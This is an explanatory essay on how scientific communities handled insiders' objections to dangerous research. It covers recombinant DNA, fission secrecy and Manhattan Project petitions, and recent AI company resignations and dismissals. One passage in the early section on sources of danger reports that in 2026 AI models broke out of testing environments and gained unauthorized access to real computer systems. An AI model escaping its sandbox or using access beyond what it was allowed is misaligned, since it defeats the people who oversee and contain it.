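# How scientific communities have handled internal dissent over dangerous research

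## What counts as internal dissent over dangerous research?

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and urged him not to do an experiment. Berg's group planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumors in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Months later Berg agreed to postpone the work, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

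Some physicists, virologists, geneticists and computer scientists have come to think that a line of research in their own field is too dangerous to pursue or publish, and have said so to colleagues who disagree. The main disputes have concerned nuclear fission and the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), enhanced viruses, heritable changes to human embryos, "mirror" bacteria built from reversed versions of life's molecules, and artificial intelligence. Nearly the whole field agreed to wait in one or two of these disputes, while in others the work went ahead and an objector lost a job or a security clearance.

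### Where the danger comes from

A dangerous research direction is a line of work that some qualified researchers think could cause large harm, by accident, through misuse or in its intended use. This includes research that did not prove dangerous, such as recombinant DNA experiments. Berg told Discover magazine decades later that billions of such experiments had produced no untoward incident. Leaving out false alarms would make dissenters look as if they were always right.

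Pollack was worried about an accident in which bacteria carrying tumor genes might infect laboratory workers and spread. Scientists may also worry about misuse, where someone else uses the results to cause harm. They call work with both helpful and harmful applications dual-use research, and much of biology fits that description. For example, a paper on the mutations that let a flu virus spread between mammals can help a health agency watch for those mutations or help a terrorist create them. The scientists who advised the American government against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were mainly afraid of the weapon's intended use, rather than an accident or misuse.

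The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger may do nothing about another. Airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers make an accident less likely, but they don't stop a hostile reader from using the published method or address the danger of research meant to produce a weapon.

One experiment can also raise several worries. Pollack heard of Berg's plan from Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory. Distillations magazine reports that Mertz already feared that success might be a step toward eugenics and the genetic engineering of humans. When biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to settle the matter, they discussed laboratory safety but not ethics or bioterrorism. Berg said they left those topics out deliberately because they had only three days.

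AI research raises these dangers at the same time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These were accidents in the sense used above. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, has warned of misuse. She says AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, which could enable large-scale cyberattacks if there are no safeguards. Her comment accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. The statement itself concerns a deliberate goal of those companies, automating AI research. The signers think this could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

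### Insiders, outsiders and people who merely disagree

Internal dissent is objection by people inside the field, project or organization that does the research. Some of these people are closer to the work than others. Mertz worked in the laboratory, while Pollack only worked in the same field. An employee who objects to a company's product is even closer to the people who make the decisions, and depends on them for a salary.

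Outside protest can matter just as much, but scientists find it easier to dismiss. Berg liked to tell of a senator who said he had never got past high school chemistry and could not possibly understand recombinant DNA, but wanted it prohibited as the most dangerous research ever conducted in the United States. Nobody could dismiss Pollack as ignorant of the science. Insiders also tend to hear of a plan early, when it is still easy to change. They can still be wrong, though, and most of them have something to gain from the work. The physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2000 that debates about catastrophic risk should include experts with no stake in the experiment.

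Kent's objection helps distinguish dissent from ordinary disagreement about facts, because it concerned how much risk physicists may impose on everyone else. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts the dispute. Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, one group of physicists calculated that the chance of its producing an Earth-destroying form of matter was at most two in a hundred million, and called that bound safe. Kent replied that a risk of that size came to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that no one would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

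AI Impacts also describes an older disagreement, over whether the atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, telling her that he would have stopped work if the chance of ignition had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, later insisted that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. This dispute was about physics and about what people said. Such a dispute becomes dissent only when somebody concludes that colleagues should stop, wait, withhold a result or proceed on different terms.

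People who want to continue the research usually have arguments about both facts and values too. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects and that early batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained it, apparently without causing harm. He also thought the experiment was extremely important, since SV40 has very few genes and one of them seemed able to turn a normal cell cancerous. Someone who believes both of those things will see drawbacks to delay and no benefits.

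*Pacing the Frontier* is a borderline case. It had 1,171 signatures at one count, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported a higher figure by July 29. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It is hard to see how a chief executive can dissent from his own company. The statement also asks the American government, not the companies, to act. It calls for support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing all the companies down together, arguing that competition keeps each from slowing alone. Signing may well be dissent for junior employees, but for the executives it looks more like a request for someone to change the rules under which they intend to keep competing.

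### Leaving, speaking up and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard terms for how people respond when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving and complain first.

The possibility of exit gives voice some of its force, because managers listen harder to someone who might leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the complaint loses its best advocates. Hirschman also saw that some organizations produce things nobody can escape by leaving. A physicist who quits a bomb project, for example, still lives in a world with the bomb. That is a real reason to stay and argue, but also a very convenient one. Hirschman, who wrote during the Vietnam War, had in mind officials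 who privately opposed the war and told themselves that they could do more good by keeping their posts.

People combine exit and voice in different ways. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in late 1944, chose exit without voice by letting colleagues believe that he was going for personal reasons. Jacob Coxon used both in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, used voice without exit when he replied, while still on the staff, that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our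 lives*.

Anthropic's founders had themselves quit OpenAI to start what they presented as a more responsible company. They might say that a careful developer near the front of the field can set standards for the rest, but Coxon complains that the result is two companies racing each other.

How an insider objects is separate from how colleagues and employers respond. An objection is *voiced* if it reaches the public or people who could act on it, and nobody blocks it or punishes the objector. It may still achieve nothing. It is *suppressed* if someone in authority blocks it or retaliates, for instance by dismissing or demoting the objector or removing their security clearance. It is *institutionalized* once it has a regular place in how the work gets done, such as a review committee or an official channel for complaints. Some objectors are whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or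 danger to someone with the power to act. The term fits Pollack poorly, because he simply phoned Berg and did not accuse him of wrongdoing.

The same objection can move from one of these conditions to another, and outsiders cannot always tell which applies. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts, and OpenAI has not made public the details that would show which is right.

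### Pauses and home-made rules

When dissenters persuade their field, the usual first result is a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met. Berg recalled that he and his colleagues picked out only three kinds of experiment for the biologists' moratorium of 1974, though people often remember it as a halt to genetic engineering. The group saw no harm in moving *E. coli* genes into *E. coli*, which he said anyone could do in a kitchen sink. A moratorium also lasts only as long as its least willing member complies. This weakness is closely related to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one of many independent actors can take it alone.

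A longer-lasting result is self-governance, in which researchers mainly make and enforce the rules themselves. The best-known example is recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* credits scientists' sense of professional obligation, and adds that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold the money. AI companies that pay for their own research have no outside funder with that power.

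### The cases side by side

| Case | Disputed work | Who objected | Decision | What happened to the objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Publishing data that pointed toward a nuclear chain reaction | Leo Szilard and a few other physicists | A Paris group published in 1939; American journals began holding papers back in 1940 | Szilard joined the bomb project |
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Building the bomb after the German threat faded; dropping it on cities without warning | Rotblat; Szilard, James Franck and others in Chicago | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Rotblat left; Szilard's petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing |
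| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–54 | A far more powerful weapon | A government advisory committee under Robert Oppenheimer | Truman ordered the work to continue in 1950 | Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | Moving genes between species | Pollack, then Berg and others | Moratorium in 1974, Asilomar in 1975, NIH guidelines in 1976 (National Library of Medicine) | Berg led the response and later won a Nobel Prize |
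| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–93 | Missile defense, partly in space | David Parnas, a software engineer on an advisory panel; academics who pledged to refuse its money | The program continued | Parnas resigned from the panel and kept his academic career |
| Brookhaven collider, 1999–2000 | High-energy collisions of heavy atoms | Members of the public, then Kent | A committee of physicists found no danger and the collider started | Kent published his criticism (AI Impacts) |
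| Messages to extraterrestrials, from about 2005 | Sending powerful signals into space | The writer David Brin and others in the field | A committee drafted principles in 2007 that were never adopted | Colleagues largely ignored them, by Brin's account (AI Impacts) |
| Enhanced bird flu, 2011–17 | Gain-of-function research: here, experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly | Biosecurity advisers, epidemiologists and some virologists | Researchers paused in 2012; journals published the papers that year; the United States paused some funding from 2014 to 2017 | They carried on the argument from their academic posts |
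| Heritable genome editing, 2015–19 | Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | Many leading geneticists, including inventors of the technique | A 2015 summit called it irresponsible for the time being; He Jiankui announced edited twins in 2018 | The objectors kept their standing; a Chinese court imprisoned He |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | AI to analyze military drone footage | Thousands of employees | Google let the contract lapse | Some resigned |
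| OpenAI departures, 2024 | Developing advanced AI with, in the critics' view, too little attention to safety | Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and others | Development continued | They resigned; OpenAI then dropped contract terms that kept leavers from criticizing it |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Building mirror-image bacteria | Scientists, some of whom had worked toward it | They urged researchers not to build it and funders not to pay for it | Some gave up their own projects |
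| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | The race toward self-improving AI | Coxon, with two serving Anthropic employees agreeing (Associated Press) | Both companies continued development | Coxon left |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Disputed: how staff shared safety information with outsiders | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | OpenAI fired them (ABC News) | They published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups |

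### The disputes that left no record

Universities may treat dissenters better than weapons programs and companies do, as the last column suggests, but the table cannot establish this because its cases are not a random sample. AI Impacts searched for episodes in which scientists had considered whether their own research might end the world, and found five. Readers of its essay soon proposed more, including the quarantine of returning Apollo astronauts.

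Dissent is easiest to miss when it succeeds quietly, because a researcher who mentions a plan over lunch, hears a good objection and drops the idea leaves no record. Pollack's call is famous because of the letter and the conference that came later. Loyalty to a field also keeps disputes private. Brin considered taking the argument over messages to extraterrestrials to journalists, but preferred to keep it among colleagues, partly because publicity might damage the field's reputation. In weapons work, the law requires secrecy, and the public learned only many years afterward that physicists had wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

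People also keep some doubts to themselves. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said they feared that the company's communications about the affair had chilled open disagreement over safety. If they are right, employees have held back objections in meetings, and no archive will contain what they left unsaid. Even a dispute with many witnesses can leave a muddled record. Time magazine reported that Berg listened politely when Pollack called, but Berg, at 78, remembered telling him to go to hell.

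The missing successes make self-governance look worse than it is, while the missing doubts make organizations look more tolerant than they are. The harms of caution are missing too, since no one can list the treatments that arrived late because a laboratory waited. So the table can show how an objection gained support or got lost in a particular case, but the share of its rows in which someone suffered for speaking is very weak evidence of the next person's odds.

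Judging warnings by whether they proved right raises a further problem. If scientists had ignored a correct warning that an experiment would kill everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Every ignored warning of extinction must therefore look mistaken so far, whatever the real risk was. It seems fairer to ask also whether a warning was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Berg judged his own that way in 2007, when he said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had had no data to go on, and that prudence had been sensible. His opponents could fairly reply that almost any false alarm passes that test, unless someone also considers what was lost through the delay.

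## Can scientists agree to keep a dangerous discovery secret?

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, asked his colleagues to go on experimenting with uranium but to keep the results out of the journals, where German scientists would read them. Pollack, by contrast, wanted Berg to drop an experiment. Szilard was afraid that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. He did not oppose the bomb itself at that point, and his petition against using one came only in 1945.

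### Counting neutrons

A few weeks earlier, physicists had learned that a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus in two. One such split, or fission, releases far too little energy to notice. A bomb or a power station needs each fission to cause others, in a chain reaction. Since neutrons cause fission, this can happen only if fission itself releases enough neutrons.

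One neutron per fission is too few to sustain a chain reaction, because some neutrons escape from the material and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them split another nucleus. Each fission then leads to k = νf more. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is 1 and grows if k is above 1. If each fission releases two neutrons, at least half of them must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, but at 2.5, roughly the true figure, 40% is enough. If k were 2, the number of fissions would double at each step, and about 80 steps would split as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

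Anyone who knew ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, could judge whether a bomb or a reactor was worth a government's attention. It was the number Szilard most wanted to keep secret.

### Szilard and Fermi

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, when nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain one. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable and suspected him of wanting money from the patent. Their reaction was somewhat understandable. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with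 Alex Wellerstein* (2014) and points out that no experiment supported his speculations at the time.

Szilard recalled in a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that when he heard the news of fission he said to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" Wells had imagined atomic bombs in a novel. Szilard took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who had just escaped from Fascist Italy. Fermi replied "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy.

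Fermi thought it unlikely that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and he believed that publication was basic to scientific morality. Szilard later said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris working on the same problem. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he asked that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. But he also told Joliot that the letter's only purpose was to explain a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own uranium experiments but not secrecy. When weeks passed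 without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, without yet saying how many.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished their papers on March 15, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing them.

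When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He argued that Joliot would have to stop publishing too if the Americans kept withholding their results, because they could read his results without revealing their own.

### Why Joliot published

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris at the end of March with a better plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could make a devastating explosive or that anyone could hide important results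 from the military, but he agreed to the plan.

Joliot discussed the cable at length with his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The group also hoped to develop nuclear power, and would struggle to raise money if someone else published first. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. The French also saw an American news release that wrongly credited the Washington group with having already made their discovery. They thought a bomb, which they pictured as tons of natural uranium, was many years away if it was possible at all.

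They were right about that kind of bomb. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating out a large amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, and nobody had discovered plutonium. Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now," and the Columbia group released its papers too.

On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. George Thomson, a British physicist, decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. By May, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) was openly discussing the danger that a mass of uranium might explode.

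It is hard to say how long silence would have lasted if Joliot had agreed. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing of fission. German physicists could surely have thought of it too, and eventually counted the neutrons themselves. But Szilard's pact would have needed to hold for only five months, until war broke out in September and scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway.

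### The American journals close

America was still neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to intervene. He suggested extra pay for young scientists who held papers back, since they had not yet made their names. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the committee told him that the scientists might censor themselves, but that the government would do nothing.

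Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Fermi and Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep that result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually took Szilard's side. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split. That element, plutonium, was the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

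In June 1940, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then organized a way to keep fission research secret. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he talked a committee of its research council into taking up censorship. He headed the committee's uranium subcommittee and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors to arrange for them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group would pass these around by mail, release the harmless ones and show the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Breit expected to publish everything eventually, with its original date and a note thanking the authors for their public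 spirit, so the system delayed papers rather than banning them, much like the later staged release of some AI models. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. When Berkeley chemists identified plutonium that winter, they sent their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

Several things had changed since Joliot's refusal. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed agreement from scientists in only one country, nearly all of whom sent their important papers to the same journal. He offered authors a dated record of priority from a committee of respected colleagues, whereas Joliot had received a cable from people he hardly knew.

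### What the silence achieved

Fermi's carbon measurement is the usual example of a secret that mattered. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily but absorbs few of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice, and the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water and never had enough. Weart thought publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

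More recent work makes that less likely. *Piles of piles* (2020) still attributes the German choice to Bothe's error, but *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who held that Bothe had measured correctly and that his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the experiment with modern data. They found that Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, the same value Fermi used. The greater problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and made up about seven of every million atoms in the German graphite.

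Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found that boron within months. A German army review in February 1942 took his finding into account but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Graphite was made from coke, and German steelmakers were severely short of it. The Americans got their clean graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania company happened to be using. Learning Fermi's number could not have got Germany that coke, though it might have led someone to look for cleaner carbon sooner. But Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had predicted almost the same number in 1939. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that could have used the information apparently failed to notice it.

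Turner's silence did little to delay Germany either, since by Ord's account German scientists worked out the plutonium idea themselves about two months later. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy was still reasonable, because Szilard could not know about German coke in 1940 and delaying a paper did the Allies little harm.

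Withholding papers also helped reveal the work it was meant to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that articles on fission had vanished from foreign journals and that the best-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He correctly inferred that America was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. (Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but the letter came two years later.) Breit's committee had let harmless papers through, but these could not disguise the absence of the best-known physicists. Soviet spies were gathering evidence too, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive.

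The physicists also expected their secrecy to be temporary. Wellerstein told Grace that control of it passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army, and that it became permanent. Some writers on AI policy see that history as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument that secrecy can damage an organization's deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation.

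### The unilateralist's curse

As in 1939, a discovery is hard to keep secret when several groups have made it. If each of n groups independently has probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p = 0.1, that chance is about 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty, even though each group has a 90% chance of staying silent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that someone can take a harmful action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, even when everyone means well. In its model, each actor estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, on a scale where a typical error is 1. A single actor then goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time, but among four actors the chance that at least one does is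 about half. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, much as an auction tends to be won by the bidder who most overrated the prize.

The physicists of 1939 do not fit the model perfectly. Joliot wanted credit and funding as well as the common good. The groups' decisions also weren't independent. Joliot published partly because he expected others to, and Fermi gave up on silence because Joliot had published. Fear that others will publish can make publication more likely than the formula implies, while a trusted agreement can make it less likely.

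Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is awkward when the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.
- Each can assume that the others have looked at the same choice and declined, and mark down their own estimate accordingly. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error.
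- Each can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, by following existing rules, holding a majority vote or imagining how one would go.

In March 1939, Fermi asked a journal to delay publication, although he still thought secrecy was wrong. Breit's committee later gave physicists a standing body to defer to on such decisions.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong thinks the curse often matters less than the arithmetic implies. A chemist can safely pass on a promising but possibly harmful molecule, because later trials exist to catch the harm. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the danger is greatest with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where no such safeguard exists. All three conditions applied to Joliot's decision.

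### The person who is right alone

The same reasoning could silence someone with a justified warning. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the study presumably thought it should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against leaking it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people who did good by defying those around them. It argues that punishment, loyalty and the wish to fit in already hold back far too many people.

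Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They add that even if defiance has done more good than harm so far, some situations still call for restraint. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have counted outsiders in his imagined vote. This suggestion seems too easy, because almost anyone who wants to act alone can imagine that the public would agree.

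It is more useful to ask whether the lone person would release a warning or the dangerous information itself. If ten insiders know of a hidden danger and each has a 10% chance of speaking up, the same formula gives a 65% chance that the public hears of it, which is good if the warning is sound. In February 1939 Szilard was nearly alone in wanting to keep fission research secret, but he could argue with Fermi and write to Joliot without publishing anything a bomb-maker could use. If he was wrong, his colleagues could ignore him, but nobody could take back a result once *Nature* had published it. Ellsberg could not give his evidence without revealing secrets, because the evidence was the classified documents.

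## What became of dissent inside the American nuclear weapons program?

By 1944 the secrecy that Szilard had once urged on other physicists was law, and it applied to him too. The army ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, under General Leslie Groves. A scientist with doubts could not publish them or freely discuss them with a friend at another laboratory. He could tell his superiors, but they might not pass his doubts on.

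### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came with the British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account* he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to go home.

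The laboratory's intelligence chief used a thick file to accuse Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted the accusation, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe on a private matter, which left him vulnerable. The chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so his silence was less voluntary than it looked. Rotblat and James Chadwick, who led the British team, agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

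Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Some of those who stayed told Rotblat that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work and would argue about its use after the test. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he believed, were content to let someone else decide. He was recalling these conversations some forty years later, so his account is weak evidence of how common each view was. Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that Richard Feynman, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, said he had forgotten, in the race to finish, to think about why he had joined.

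### The Franck Report

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work on the bomb and had more time to think. The younger ones held seminars on the bomb's consequences despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the German refugee physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote to the government.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign physicists knew the basic science and other countries might need only three or four years to catch up. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.) Since an attacker could destroy many cities at once, Franck's committee saw no good protection except an international agreement with inspections.

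The committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement on nuclear weapons was likely. If agreement was possible, it argued, an attack would destroy the necessary trust, because few countries would believe an American proposal to abolish a weapon that America had secretly built and suddenly used. If agreement was impossible, an arms race was coming, and America should delay its start by not even revealing that the bomb worked. The committee's best-known proposal, to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, therefore made sense mainly if there was hope of agreement. The members also accepted that America might later use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

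Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save. Byers points out that this was unfair, because the report had mentioned American lives and argued that other considerations might outweigh them. Compton also wrote that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning about the next one. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

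Franck's report, dated June 11, probably came too late anyway. Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb, and on June 1 it had agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Compton had told senior colleagues in Chicago that the committee existed, but apparently not what it would recommend. At its May 31 meeting, the committee had also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists," as Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*.

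Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, were the four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. They replied on June 16 in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that their colleagues disagreed, and described the case for a demonstration fairly. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They leaned toward colleagues who believed that using the bomb would save American lives and improve international prospects, and who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. They wanted America to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Although they gave political and military advice, they disclaimed any special competence in either field.

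### The petition and the poll

Szilard had already tried to bypass the army. In the spring of 1945 he got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt asking for a meeting, but Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable.

In July 1945, Szilard tried a petition. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. Some objected to his first wording, and the final version was milder. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 others in Chicago conceded that atomic attacks might be effective in war. They asked President Truman not to order any unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

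At the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 67 scientists signed a version of Szilard's petition that asked for the bomb to be demonstrated before it was used. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counted about 152 signatures in the archives, including his own.

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, ask its scientists what they wanted. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

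| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the least cost in American military lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
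| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who served under Groves, added the first two rows and later wrote that 61% favored using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. Adding the second and third rows shows that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Both sums are right, but the second option, "a military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Still, only 15% chose the option with no demonstration or further chance to surrender before full use.

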